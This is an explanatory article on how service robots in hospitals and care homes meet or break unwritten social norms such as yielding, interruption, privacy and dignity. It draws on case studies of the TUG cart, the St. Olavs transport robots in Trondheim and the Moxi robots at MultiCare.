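# How service robots in hospitals and care homes follow or break unwritten social norms

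## The robots, the places they work in and the norms they meet

A service robot is a robot that does useful work for people outside manufacturing. In hospitals and care homes, service robots carry supplies, disinfect rooms, patrol wards, keep residents company and talk with patients. Surgical robots are a separate subject. The people in these places already share many unwritten norms, which are rules they follow and expect each other to follow although no document states them. These norms cover who gives way in a corridor, when one may speak to a busy nurse, who may see a patient undressed, and how one talks to a man who can no longer feed himself. A robot commits a norm violation when it breaks a norm that applies, even if nobody is injured.

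### Kinds of robot

Delivery robots are, roughly, cupboards on wheels. Their loads include laboratory samples, blood products, medicines, laundry and meals, according to *Robots in hospitals*, a page by the German logistics research institute Fraunhofer IML. Toyota's *Coexistence With the In-Hospital Transport Robot Potaro* reports that 24 of these robots have worked in the company's own hospital in Japan since May 2023. Disinfection robots treat rooms with ultraviolet light or spray. Patrol robots make rounds, sometimes at night and into patients' rooms. Companion robots, such as the robotic seal Paro, give residents something to stroke and respond to. Conversational robots ask questions and record the answers. The robot in *FollowUpBot* (2025) drives to the bedside after an operation, interviews the patient and writes a report.

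Prototypes far outnumber robots in daily use, or did until recently. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* (Ohneberg, Stöbich and colleagues, 2023) reviewed publications up to January 2022, excluding companion robots, and found 39 systems, of which it classed 16 per cent as in practical use and the rest as in development or testing. The use of delivery robots has since grown, but *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics* describes the published evidence on mobile robots in clinical laboratories as sparse and often drawn from pilots or vendors.

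### How a mobile robot finds its way

*Depth-Aware Path Planning and Collision Avoidance for Robotic Nursing Assistants* (Thakur, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical navigation system. On the robot's first tour of the building, a laser scanner measures the distance to walls and furniture, and software turns the readings into a map, a grid of squares marked free, occupied or unknown. On later trips, the robot compares new scans with this map to work out where it is. A planner, the software that chooses a route or a sequence of actions, then computes a path across the free squares to the destination.

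The map doesn't show people or recently parked trolleys, so a second layer of software handles obstacles that aren't on it. In this design, a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in its picture, covers the floor ahead in five zones from left to right. If the nearest object is closer than a set safe distance, the robot turns away from it, or stops if the object is straight ahead. If the robot has hardly moved for a set time, the planner calculates a new route. The design includes the camera because lasers miss some objects. In the team's laboratory trials, the laser failed to detect a bottle and two boxes and detected only part of a chair, while the camera detected all four.

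The same software computes a risk score, R = w_G σ_G + w_R σ_R, where σ_G is how far the robot has strayed from its planned path, σ_R is how close the nearest obstacle is, and the two weights add up to one. If R exceeds a threshold, the robot stops, makes a short avoiding movement and plans again. The formula is adequate for avoiding collisions, but it has no term for what the obstacle is or where it is going, so a linen trolley and a bed with a patient in it give the same score at the same distance.

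Other designs put some of this knowledge into the map. The map in *FollowUpBot* marks beds and restricted zones, and the robot slows down as it nears the patient. When a robot cannot solve a problem alone, a person may help remotely. Fraunhofer IML's *A Game-Changer for Hospital Logistics* describes a system in which a blocked transport robot sends an error report to a control station. An operator there puts on smart glasses, sees images of the robot's surroundings and takes over the controls.

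### Wards and care homes compared with streets

*Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) reports on more than 120 hours of fieldwork among delivery robots on pavements in two districts of Seoul. Pedestrians usually stepped aside, slowed down or changed direction while the robot kept to its course. If a person stood in the way, the robot honked or played a recorded voice asking to pass, but it quietly detoured around dogs, signs and boxes. Cheon and Shin call this pattern "robot privilege" and point out that it relies on people being alert enough to notice the robot and quick enough to move.

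A hospital robot cannot count on people to step aside. A patient lying on a bed in the corridor cannot move out of the way, and one with a walking frame and a drip stand can do so only slowly. The corridor may also be narrow and half full of beds and trolleys. People may be partly or fully undressed behind doors, or sometimes behind only a curtain. Patients who dislike a robot cannot go elsewhere as shoppers can, because they have to stay where their treatment is. Bai, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Considerate Human-Robot Coexistence*, interviewed nine people who had spent 14 weeks helping to design healthcare robots. Four of them wanted hospitals to respect individual preferences, for instance by asking patients beforehand whether they were comfortable with robots. The sample is small, and the proposal suits a bedside robot better than a delivery robot, which passes everybody.

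A care home is also where people live, so for residents, a robot that enters their room unannounced is entering their bedroom. *Dignity of Older Adults in Long-Term Care Facilities* (Xue, Wang and Bian, 2025) combines 27 interview-based and other qualitative studies with residents, staff and relatives. Residents associated "home" with privacy and freedom, and "facility" with exposure and restriction. Sharing a room threatened their privacy, and some described feeling humiliated when they were naked in front of other residents or opposite-sex staff.

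### What makes a norm unwritten

In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for informal rules and names four conditions for such a norm to exist. Many later writers use her account. In a hospital, for example, a porter with an empty wheelchair stands aside for a bed on its way to the operating theatre. Porters know that this rule exists and that it applies in corridors (contingency). They expect other porters to follow it (empirical expectations) and believe that others think they ought to follow it too (normative expectations). They prefer to stand aside as long as these expectations hold (conditional preference). A porter who found that nobody else stood aside any more might well lose this preference.

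In Bicchieri's account, people mostly follow norms automatically, and notice the beliefs behind them only when something goes against those beliefs. An engineer who asks nurses which rules a robot should follow in the corridor is therefore likely to get an incomplete list. Bicchieri also points out that many norms are prohibitions, such as the one against staring at someone you pass, and that when people obey a prohibition there is nothing to observe. Recordings of a well-run ward will therefore contain few examples of what people must not do there.

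A robot has no expectations about porters, so it follows a norm only in the sense that its behaviour matches what the people around it expect. Whether they expect the same of a robot as of a colleague is an empirical question, and the behaviour of the Seoul pedestrians suggests that people can form habits that favour the robot.

Safety requirements differ from norms because their purpose is to prevent harm. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) lists safety as one of eight principles for robots that move among people, separate from politeness and compliance with social norms. A robot that stops abruptly half a metre from a frightened patient has met the safety requirement but may still have behaved badly.

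Unlike an unwritten norm, a hospital policy has an author, a text and formal consequences, and the hospital can easily amend it. Breaking an unwritten norm brings gossip, a sharp word or coldness from others, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) observes that there is no simple way to change such a norm deliberately. Policies and unwritten norms often govern related behaviour. For example, a policy sets the visiting hours, but it is an unwritten norm that visitors lower their voices outside a room where a family is sitting with a dying relative.

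### Yielding, interruption, privacy and dignity

Yielding means giving way to another person in a corridor, doorway or lift according to whose errand matters more. A porter with an empty wheelchair, for example, yields to someone on a more urgent errand. Robot tests often use a cruder rule. In most of the encounters in *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022), such as a narrow doorway or a head-on approach, the robot should make room for the human, ideally so early that the human hardly notices. This rule suits a robot carrying post, but when a robot is bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, an example from Francis and colleagues, getting there matters more than politeness.

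Stopping is also a poor substitute for moving out of the way. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) compared four ways for a group of robots to behave while people evacuate a confined corridor. People preferred "Hide", a strategy that cleared the space for them. Freezing came third, ahead only of continuing along the shortest path. The study tested an evacuation, but a stationary robot takes up just as much of a corridor's width during an ordinary shift.

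An interruption is an event that takes a person's attention from a task before it is finished. When a nurse is counting out tablets, the norm is that a colleague's question about next week's rota should wait, but a patient who cannot breathe should be attended to at once. The definition is based on attention because nurses often keep working when they are interrupted. *Development and Validation of a Nursing Work Interruption Scale* defines an interruption as stopping work because of an unexpected event, which would miss many of the cases that Hong and Lee (2025) recorded in *Nurses' Work Interruptions and Responses*. Their observers followed 11 nurses on two wards of a South Korean hospital for about 180 hours and counted roughly 11 interruptions an hour on one ward and nine on the other. In about half of them, the nurse carried on with the first task while dealing with the second. Around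 a third happened during medication work, where errors can harm patients. In earlier research that Hong and Lee cite, nurses who had 12 interruptions made clinical errors at twice the rate of those who had three. Hong and Lee also stress that some interruptions are necessary, so a robot that never interrupted anyone would also break a norm.

Privacy means that information and access flow only as the setting's norms allow, so a nurse may see things that a visitor may not. The part about information comes from the theory of contextual integrity. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) argues that privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information rather than secrecy. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on five things: the subject of the information, its sender, its recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes (the "transmission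 principle"). Suppose a patient tells a nurse that he is incontinent. She can tell the night nurse at handover without breaching his privacy. If she says the same thing aloud at his bedside during visiting hours, she breaches it because the recipients now include visitors.

The theory is useful for robots because it draws attention to changes that are easy to overlook. Nissenbaum argues that a camera changes the terms on which people are seen, because they can no longer see who is looking at them. She is answering the defence that any passer-by could see the same scene. People in the picture cannot see the remote operator with the smart glasses, who is also a new recipient of the information. But contextual integrity covers only information. A robot that rolls in on a patient using a commode intrudes on him even if it records nothing, which is why the definition also includes access.

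Dignity means being treated as an adult of worth, regardless of illness or dependence. A doctor violates this norm by asking a daughter whether her father has been sleeping when he is sitting between them and able to answer. Xue and colleagues distinguish human dignity, which is innate and cannot be taken away, from social dignity, which the care environment can support or damage. The norm concerns social dignity and often overlaps with privacy. For example, *Does Humanness Matter?* mentions caregivers who leave residents with dementia on the toilet with the door open while attending to other tasks.

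Robots may sometimes protect dignity better than human carers do. Some participants in that study thought that older men in particular might feel less shame if a robot rather than a female carer helped with intimate tasks. Residents also disagree about what is demeaning. In *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health*, most residents welcomed the companion robots, but two women said that one of them, Lovot, was meant for people "more needy" than themselves.

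These norms can conflict. Imagine a delivery robot in a narrow corridor when two nurses come the other way, pushing a patient's bed to theatre. The robot should yield, but the only space it can back into is the open doorway of a shared room where a third nurse is washing a patient. It has to either intrude on that patient or hold up the bed. A porter would probably back in with his eyes on the floor, or call out first. A robot needs instructions about which norm matters more, and it can't politely look away unless someone has designed a way for it to do so.

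### Four ways to fail

If a robot carrying blood samples drives straight between a nurse and the relative she is talking to, at least four faults could be the cause.

- Nobody specified the norm. The software contains no rule about conversations, so the nurse and the relative are two obstacles with a gap between them.
- The robot could not perceive that the norm applied. There is a rule against driving through a conversation, but the system did not register that these two people were having one. This is harder than spotting a bottle on the floor. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of cleaning robots at an airport, treats the matter of who is together with whom as a navigation problem in its own right.
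- The robot ranked the task above the norm. The system detected the conversation and drove through it because the samples were due. Francis and colleagues describe social principles as extra objectives beside the robot's main one, with the context setting their relative weight. Ranking the task first is sometimes right, as with the emergency drug, and is a failure only when the errand did not justify it.
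- The layout left no compliant option. Beds stood along one wall, there was no second route, and waiting would have blocked a fire door.

Who can fix the problem depends on its cause. If a rule is missing, whoever writes the requirements has to add it, preferably with someone from the ward present. If the robot failed to detect a conversation, it needs better sensing or has to move more slowly and cautiously. The ranking of errands is a decision about hospital priorities, though an engineer may have made it by default when choosing a number. If the problem is the corridor, new software will do little, and the hospital has to move the beds, change the delivery hours or keep the robot out. More than one of these faults may be present at once, and a nurse can't tell which of them made a robot drive through her conversation.

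## A delivery cart on two kinds of hospital ward

*Robots in Organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008), which made the social behavior of hospital robots a research question, followed an autonomous delivery robot in a US hospital on and off over 15 months. It found "dramatic differences" between two kinds of ward. Staff on the post-partum units, which care for women who have just given birth, made the robot part of their routine. Staff on the medical units resisted it, although the robot behaved the same way on both.

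Mutlu and Forlizzi used ethnography, studying people at their ordinary work instead of setting up an experiment. This method suits unwritten norms because, as Bicchieri argues, people seldom notice them until something violates them. A robot that keeps violating them gets people talking. Many of the complaints in the study effectively state norms that nobody on those wards had needed to spell out before.

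The robot was TUG, a box on wheels from the Pittsburgh firm Aethon. *Learning to love to hate robots* (2009), a New Scientist article based on the study, describes how TUG carried drugs between wards, found its own way along the corridors and rode the lifts. When it reached a ward, it announced its arrival in a human-like voice. It spoke the same way whether the ward was quiet or busy, and it could not tell whether it was a good moment to interrupt. *A robot as a co-worker?* (Boinot, 2010), a short summary of the study, notes that somebody had to load the linen, and if nobody was there, the job didn't get done.

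Staff objected that the robot didn't give way to anyone in the corridors. One interviewee found it insulting to stand aside for patients when the robot "just barrels right on", and said that it lacked "the manners we teach our children". The interviewee was comparing the robot with a member of staff, so at least some people in this hospital expected it to give way as a colleague would.

### Why one kind of ward resented the robot

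Post-partum staff called TUG "a delight" and "my buddy". Staff on the medical side, which both New Scientist and Boinot identify as oncology, were more hostile. A member of the nursing staff who was on the phone told TUG to shut up and threatened to kick it in the camera if it said "TUG has arrived" again. Some staff did kick it, and more admitted they had considered it.

Mutlu and Forlizzi attribute the difference to the patients. Oncology patients could suddenly need something urgent, and staff often had to drop a task to take one of them to the operating theatre. The robot ran on a fixed schedule. If it arrived while staff were away with a patient, it could not come back at a better time or ask someone else, so they regarded it as an inefficient colleague who was no use in an emergency. On the post-partum unit, emergencies were rarer and staff had fewer tasks to handle at once.

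Who loaded the robot also mattered. The post-partum unit had a maintenance worker who did not transport patients and was always there to load the linen, so other staff could presumably enjoy the robot's visits without having to do anything. On the oncology ward, each visit required help from someone who already had other work to do.

The corridors on the medical units were also busy and cluttered, and the robot broke down in them. A stalled robot adds to the clutter, and someone has to leave a task to free it. Mutlu and Forlizzi report that people on these units thought the robot's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. This is plausible, because a delivery robot may interrupt one person while saving another a walk.

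Hong and Lee found that nurses are already interrupted often, and the cart's announcements added to this. A voice repeating that the linen has arrived is a minor interruption, but on a busy ward it competes with phone calls, and a nurse cannot tell the cart to wait as she could a porter.

The study can't fully separate resentment of the robot's manners from frustration with a tool that worked badly. The units differed in their patients, workload, loading arrangements and corridors, and nobody tried a quieter robot on the oncology ward or a busier schedule on the post-partum one. Still, interviewees said that they felt "disrespected", which suggests that they were reacting to more than a malfunction. According to Mutlu, TUG moved about independently and spoke in a human-like voice, so people expected the behaviour that goes with those abilities. If he is right, people hold a robot with a voice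 to norms that they would not apply to a silent cart.

### One polite setting for every ward

Mutlu thinks TUG's default settings happened to suit the relaxed atmosphere of the post-partum unit, while staff on the oncology ward found the same settings demanding and attention-seeking. An engineer who had tested the robot only on the post-partum unit could reasonably have concluded that its behavior was fine. A vendor therefore can't certify a robot as polite once and then send it to every ward.

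By late 2009, Aethon had responded by redesigning the cart and its controls, adjusting the volume of the voice, and making it possible to set the voice louder or softer at particular times of day. This helps with sleeping patients at night. It does much less for the nurse on the phone at two in the afternoon, because the settings don't adjust to her calls and even a softer announcement still comes at the wrong moment.

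Separate settings for each ward would work better, and Boinot similarly concludes that designers should fit a robot to the working culture of its unit. On an oncology ward, for instance, the robot might arrive silently and message the person assigned to unload it. But a silent arrival could delay a drug that somebody is waiting for. Wards also change from hour to hour. A post-partum unit stops being relaxed when a mother starts to bleed heavily, and an oncology ward may be calm at four in the morning. Ward settings would account for the average difference between wards, but the robot's sensors or the staff would have to handle changes within a ward.

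How loudly a robot should announce a delivery, and to whom, depends on the ward, but an engineer can sensibly make it give way to a patient's bed everywhere. Some later companies set out to build in social judgement from the start. According to Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, the founders of Diligent Robotics, which makes the hospital robot Moxi, wanted a machine that was "socially intelligent" in busy hallways.

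### Staff who follow the robots

Danish anthropological work about 15 years later found much the same trouble in other hospitals. Tornbjerg Eriksen (2023) did fieldwork at three hospitals for *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration at Work*. She observed, interviewed and shadowed service staff, and took guided tours with them. The robots had taken over porters' tasks, such as moving blood samples, linen and tableware between departments.

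The robots often got stuck, according to *Robots in Hospitals May Create More Work for Staff* (Togeby, 2024), a university news article about the project. Manufacturers had developed them for industry and large warehouses, where there is plenty of space and people plan everything in advance. In a hospital, a bed may stand crooked in the corridor, someone may park a scooter in the way, or an emergency patient may suddenly come out of a lift. The robots also needed more room than a person and moved slowly for safety, so staff who could not get past had to walk behind them.

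Some staff also had to follow the robots to make sure the robots did their jobs. The robots were meant to save staff long walks, but these staff still had to take them. In some hospitals, staff ended up with more tasks. Tornbjerg Eriksen also saw people sabotage the robots, partly to keep them out of the way.

Sabotage in Denmark and kicks in the United States look alike but may have different causes. The TUG complaints were largely about a robot that spoke at the wrong time and did not defer. Many of the Danish complaints were about a robot that was in the way because it was slow, wide or stuck. The robot moves slowly for safety, which would bother nobody in an open hall, but in a corridor with no room to overtake, a nurse behind it has to yield to a linen trolley the whole way. Of the four kinds of failure, this is mostly one of layout, which fits Tornbjerg Eriksen's advice to adapt the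 corridors, plan around what a day in the hospital is like, and decide who is responsible for the robots, including who gets them going again when they stop.

That last recommendation is also relevant to the older study, because the maintenance worker on the post-partum unit was, in effect, the person responsible for the robot. Mutlu and Forlizzi attribute the unit's goodwill to its patients and pace of work. They are probably right, but a busy ward might also have liked TUG better if it had a dedicated loader. Nobody seems to have compared busy wards with and without one.

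More recent evidence does not suggest the problem has gone away. Georgadarellis et al. (2026) conclude that robots in nursing are best suited for now to auxiliary and background roles, and that a larger role in patient care will depend on designs that fit the clinical workflow.

### A rude robot that people liked

St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim, Norway, has used 21 transport robots since 2006 to move food, rubbish and medical equipment. They follow fixed routes, navigate by laser and take the lifts. They also speak bluntly, in the strong local dialect rather than standard Norwegian. Norwegian SciTech News' *An automated box on wheels* (2021) translates one of their phrases as "I am a hospital robot! You need to move!"

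Søraa and Fostervold (2021), in *Social domestication of service robots*, found that many people were fond of the robots, although the reaction on the oncology ward would have suggested otherwise. The finding was accidental, since the fieldwork was about how people got around in the part of the hospital where women give birth and doctors treat children with cancer. Researchers walked with staff, patients and visitors, asking where they were going, why they went that way and how they felt, and the robots kept coming up.

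One father was walking the corridors after learning that his child's cancer was terminal. He came across a robot stuck between some trolleys, driving back and forth and ordering them to move. It made him smile, and he told the researchers it was a bright moment in a dark time. He liked that the robot had mistaken the trolleys for people.

Søraa and Fostervold attribute the affection to the dialect and the robots' apparent clumsiness, which made them seem like friendly animals that people can enjoy watching without having to interact with them. Not having to interact may matter most. The father had no medicine to count and no call to finish, so the robot didn't interrupt any work. Patients and visitors can simply watch a robot, which nurses on duty often can't do. This changes the lesson of the 2008 study somewhat, because how people receive a robot depends on what they are doing as well as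 on the ward. Even in a children's cancer department, which is hardly a relaxed place, someone with nothing to do but walk could welcome a pushy robot.

Søraa sees the robots' personality as useful because it helps people accept them, but acceptance is a poor measure of whether a robot follows norms. People forgive a lot in a funny colleague, and a hospital that counted only how many people smile at the robots would learn nothing about the people the robots delay.

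### The lift to the basement

The same robots annoyed some nurses by competing with them for the lifts. Originally, a robot's call for a lift overrode everyone else's. One nurse told the researchers that she was in a lift with a patient from recovery, the unit where people come round after an operation, when a robot claimed the lift and told her that she had to leave. The lift let her and the patient out in the basement, where they waited until the robot had finished.

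*New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, a review of research on hospital robots by Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues (2024), retells the story but leaves out the order to get out. The story comes from Søraa and Fostervold's study and rests on one nurse's recollection in an interview. The lifts at St. Olavs also talk, and when a robot is inside, a polite female voice asks people to use another lift because this one is reserved. The nurse may have heard the lift and blamed the robot, though it made no difference to her or the patient.

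Under the norm of yielding, the more important errand goes first, and here that was almost certainly the patient's. Someone who has just had an operation may be in pain, drowsy or unwell, and needs to be near staff and equipment, not in a basement corridor. Food, rubbish and most equipment can wait a few minutes. The robot's errand might have been more urgent if it were bringing something a surgeon needed at once. Even then, a human porter would ask to share the lift or wait for the next one, because people already in a lift have a claim to finish their journey. Hardly any porter would put a patient out in the basement. Giving the robot priority therefore went against two norms, one about urgency and one about who was there first.

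Of the four kinds of failure, this was mainly ranking the task above the norm. Somebody had considered who should get the lift when a robot and a person both needed it, and had decided that it should always be the robot. That rule would appeal to a logistics department, because a robot that always waits for a gap in the traffic may wait all morning. But it fixed in advance what people in hospitals decide case by case.

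Nothing in the nurse's account suggests that the robot or the lift could detect a patient, so a rule such as "patients first" would need some way to do that. This limitation doesn't change the diagnosis, because designers who know that their system cannot tell a patient from a visitor can still choose which mistake it will make, and these designers chose the one that disadvantages patients. The shared lifts contributed to the problem, but sharing them did not require giving the robots precedence.

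Søraa concludes that robots should not be able to take over lifts when sick patients need them. A plan from Oslo universitetssykehus (2023), the university hospital in Oslo, has a different rule, under which a robot may enter only an empty lift and nobody else can use the lift while the robot is inside. This would have spared the nurse her trip to the basement. It would not help a nurse waiting on the landing with a patient, because the lifts are reserved in advance so that they are ready when a robot arrives. The plan lets staff in the goods reception give urgent consignments priority, but only over the robots' other errands. In the corridors, the robots are to drive around boxes and ask people to move, the same arrangement that Cheon and Shin saw on the pavements of Seoul.

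A cheaper remedy, which would need no perception, is a key switch or staff card that cancels a robot's reservation. This would leave the judgement to the nurse, who already knows how ill her patient is. Some people would no doubt use it when they were merely in a hurry, and the linen would sometimes be late.

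## Moxi robots in the MultiCare hospitals

Moxi is a hospital delivery robot, about five feet tall and 300 pounds, with one arm and round LED eyes. Diligent Robotics of Austin, Texas, makes it. The founders, Andrea Thomaz and Vivian Chu, spent several years in academic research on AI and social robots before they set out to build a "socially intelligent" one, according to Proof News. That background made Moxi more likely than most delivery robots to follow hospital social norms. MultiCare, a hospital group in Washington State, ran as many as 14 of the robots and then stopped using them.

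### How the designers tried to make it polite

Thomaz described the prototype's design to Ackerman in *Moxi Prototype from Diligent Robotics Starts Helping Out in Hospitals*. Diligent made Moxi smaller than its predecessor so that it would feel less obstructive on a busy ward. Its moving lights and turning head were meant to show people what it was about to do. Fetch Robotics supplied the wheeled base and the software for planning paths and avoiding obstacles. Diligent was also developing "the social intelligence to avoid humans differently than objects". Thakur and colleagues do not make this distinction in their risk score.

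Thomaz also acknowledged that the company had not worked out how to fit Moxi into work that changes all day. She expected the robot to do best with supplies that staff would need at a time known hours ahead, and less well in an emergency department.

The prototype's arm picked supplies out of bins, and Thomaz said the robot needed no help at either end of a trip. In the MultiCare hospitals, staff put items into Moxi's compartments, and the arm dealt with doors and lifts. *The Hospital Robots among Us* (Nusbaum, 2023) describes Moxi holding a badge up to an automatic door in Tacoma, after which its blue eyes turned into pink hearts. It made cartoonish noises and told staff, "I'm here to pick something up," according to the American Hospital Association's *Telling the Hospital Story*. At Deaconess Hospital in Spokane, at least, it stayed out of patients' rooms, according to The Spokesman-Review's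 *Deaconess rolls out nurse robots amid staff shortages*, so the norms of corridors and lifts applied to it but most of those about privacy and dignity did not.

### From 2023 to August 2025

MultiCare first tested Moxi in 2023, in a three-month trial of four robots at Deaconess. That May, MultiCare (2023) announced four more for Tacoma General and Mary Bridge Children's Hospital. Good Samaritan Hospital in Puyallup received Moxi that summer. At the peak, 14 robots worked in five hospitals.

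MultiCare presented Moxi as a response to nurses' requests. In *More Than a Helper*, MultiCare executives Busick and Jackson write that management learned from 52 listening sessions with 1,000 nurses that nurses spent too much time hunting for supplies. In *Tacoma General's newest employee works 22 hours a day*, the nurses' union, the Washington State Nurses Association (WSNA), said it did not oppose the robot in principle but objected that MultiCare was bringing in technology without involving nurses. Both accounts can be true, since nurses may well have complained about fetching supplies without being asked whether a robot should do it.

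Good Samaritan gave up its robots in July 2024, but sources give different dates for the end of the whole programme. *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*, an article on Nurse.org, puts it in early 2025. *Saying goodbye to Moxi, the AI-powered robot*, the union's mock obituary (Nodell, 2026), gives only the year 2025 and adds that the robot had been in use for less than two years. The best evidence for the date at Tacoma General is an August 2025 email in which management told staff that "utilization of the robots was not extensive". The robots had been there for 27 months by then, so the union's "less than two years" is wrong for Tacoma General, though it fits Good Samaritan.

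MultiCare's spokesman also told Nurse.org that the robots' cost did not match their use. The official reason for ending the programme was therefore low use, which the nurses' accounts help to explain.

### What the nurses described

Most of the detail comes from nurses at Good Samaritan and Tacoma General who spoke to Proof News. The last complaint in the table is from Nodell.

| What nurses reported | Kind of failure | Reason |
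|---|---|---|
| Moxi followed a nurse into a lift and wedged her into a corner until it got off | Norm violation, perhaps with a malfunction | People who board a lift leave the others a way out |
| It got lost between floors | Malfunction | A porter who loses his way breaks no norm |
| It called for help at lift buttons | Both | It could not do its own job, and it interrupted other people's |
| It went back and forth in front of the lifts, unable to choose one | Malfunction; both if people were waiting | It would have stood in their way |
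| It spun in circles when something blocked its charging spot | Malfunction | The plan failed and the robot had no other |
| It needed a human escort | Malfunction | The escort did what the robot could not |
| Nurses would not give it blood samples | Malfunction | They expected it to get lost |
| It was "annoying" and often in the way | Probably a norm violation | The complaint is too vague to be sure |

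Moxi's trouble was mostly that it didn't work well enough, whereas much of the resentment in the 2008 TUG study concerned a robot that spoke as designed but at a bad moment. Technical and social failures are hard to separate, though, because a robot that fails in a corridor usually does so in front of somebody who has to deal with it.

For example, Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse at Good Samaritan, said that she and her colleagues feared the robot would not get blood samples to the laboratory before they became unusable. The nurses would then have had to discard the samples and start again, delaying care for critically ill patients. They declined to take that risk, and the article reports no sample that Moxi spoiled. Thomaz had also thought the prototype least suited to work like that of Lapkin's ward, where needs arise suddenly and cannot wait.

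### The nurse in the corner of the lift

A Tacoma General nurse, who asked for anonymity because she feared retaliation from her employer, gave a second-hand account of a colleague's encounter with Moxi in a lift. The colleague was going up a couple of floors when the robot got in after her and wedged her into a corner. She couldn't get out, so she rode to the robot's floor, waited for it to leave and went back down.

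At St. Olavs, the rule about reserved lifts put a patient out. Here the robot apparently took whatever space was left. A porter boarding with a trolley would leave a gap for the nurse, or step out at the next floor to let her off and then get back in. He has to understand that she has her own floor to get to, which is too obvious for anyone to think of writing down. He would also move if she asked, but few nurses could push a 300-pound robot aside.

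The account doesn't show which of the four faults was responsible. There may have been no rule about other passengers, the robot may have failed to detect her or stopped in the wrong place, or the lift may have been too small for a robot and a person to share comfortably. The Oslo hospital's rule that a robot may enter only an empty lift would have prevented the episode in any of these cases, but in a busy building the robot might wait a long time for one. A less restrictive rule would let the robot enter only if whoever is inside would still have a clear path to the door.

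### Asking busy people for help

Nobody would mind if a robot asked for help at a lift once or twice, as a new colleague might. The norm concerns when to ask and whom, and a nurse hurrying to a patient is the wrong person to ask. But Moxi, as Lapkin described it, called for help whenever it reached a lift button.

The same problem can arise with robots that work perfectly. In *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) replayed 33,079 transport requests from the university hospital in Freiburg, Germany, in a computer simulation with two delivery robots, neither of them a Moxi. Each robot trip required one worker to load the goods and another to receive them, and some trips also required cleaning. Under one dispatch rule, the computer used forecasts of how late deliveries would be to assign each trip to a robot or a human porter. With this rule, 46 per cent of robot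 trips began when every porter was busy, compared with 18 per cent when the computer assigned trips to robots at random.

This happens because robots are slower than porters, so the rule tends to assign a porter unless waiting for one would make deliveries late. It therefore sends robots mostly when porters are scarce, and the robots then need those same porters. When Siwek and Świetlicka allowed a robot to set out only if an idle worker could serve it, calls to staff fell by half and deliveries became more punctual. Using only human porters still gave the lowest average lateness. However, the handling times are assumptions, and the simulated hospital had porters to spare, which puts the robots at a disadvantage.

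Something similar could easily happen on a ward without dispatch software. Nurses are most likely to send for a robot when they are too busy to walk, so they are also too busy to help it if it gets stuck.

Lapkin said that a handler eventually had to accompany Moxi at Good Samaritan, and that this became a running joke among the staff. An escort solves the social problem, since the handler can hold the lift, apologise and keep the robot out of the way, but the hospital then pays for both a robot and a person to make one delivery. Nodell also writes that the robots needed an escort between floors and so never saved much time.

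Ross Koppel, a professor of medical informatics quoted by Proof News, points to a loss that better navigation would not fix. A nurse on an errand may pass a patient who is in distress or short of breath, or a monitor showing something alarming. The unwritten norm is that she stops, whatever she is carrying. A robot would complete the same delivery without stopping, but it can't be said to have ignored anyone because it has no means of noticing.

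### The maker's case

Thomaz did not deny to Proof News that the early deployments were difficult. She called MultiCare an important early partner that had helped Diligent "refine elevator integration", and said it had kept engineers at the hospitals for an extended period to fix problems quickly. She did not mention the nurse in the corner in her quoted replies.

She did answer the complaint that the hospitals already had pneumatic tubes for sending things between floors. She said tubes carry small, urgent items between fixed points, while Moxi takes bulkier loads and makes several stops. The distinction is fair, but it suggests that blood samples, which Diligent lists among Moxi's routine deliveries, should go by tube.

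MultiCare initially reported success. According to Busick and Jackson, the robots made 9,955 deliveries in three and a half months and saved staff 4.92 million steps, or about 494 per delivery. A delivery saved steps only if someone would otherwise have made the trip and nobody walked beside the robot. One Good Samaritan nurse said that she and her colleagues used Moxi most often to send sweets to other floors, and the delivery count would presumably include those trips. The executives also report that patients and visitors took selfies with the robot and praised it in surveys. In Trondheim, too, people with no work to finish had enjoyed the robots.

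Moxi seems to be doing better at other hospitals. Serve Robotics (2026) reported nearly 100 robots in over 25 hospital facilities and more than 1.25 million completed deliveries when it announced in January 2026 that it would buy Diligent. Proof News asked 14 hospitals that had used Moxi whether they still did. Five said yes. The other nine did not answer, and they may have stopped using the robot or may just not respond to journalists. Children's Hospital Los Angeles increased its fleet from two robots to three, according to Diligent Robotics (2026), and a hospital is unlikely to pay for a third robot if the first two are often lost.

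The published pilot results are also favourable. For *Robotics and the Impact on Nursing Practice*, Tietze and McBride (2020) visited three pilot sites in Texas and collected the views of nurses, other staff and managers. The main themes were efficient delivery of supplies, more productive nurses, more time with patients and a positive emotional response. They concluded that the robots suited repetitive, low-risk tasks. The American Nurses Association produced the study in collaboration with Diligent, and the sites had leaders and nurses who were keen on innovation.

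Georgadarellis and colleagues summarise further pilot results in *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (2026). At one site, deliveries grew significantly over four weeks, and every patient's fall-risk sign came to match the electronic record. Another pilot found that Moxi delivered medicines four times faster than before, although the earlier delivery times were staff's informal estimates. These results measure output, and a robot could achieve all of them while still breaking social norms, for example by blocking nurses' way out of a lift.

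### How much weight the accounts can bear

The complaints about Moxi's behavior come from four nurses at two hospitals. Only Lapkin and Ruth Gelbach, both from Good Samaritan, gave their names. The robot also arrived during a dispute about staffing. Gelbach said that overworked nurses had been asking for "break nurses", colleagues who would cover for them while they rested, and that the money spent on the robot suggested that robots were worth paying for and nurses were not. Headlines collected by WSNA show that Good Samaritan's nurses reached a deal to avert a strike in June 2023, the summer Moxi arrived. The union that wrote the obituary was campaigning for more staff, and the robot's failure helped its case.

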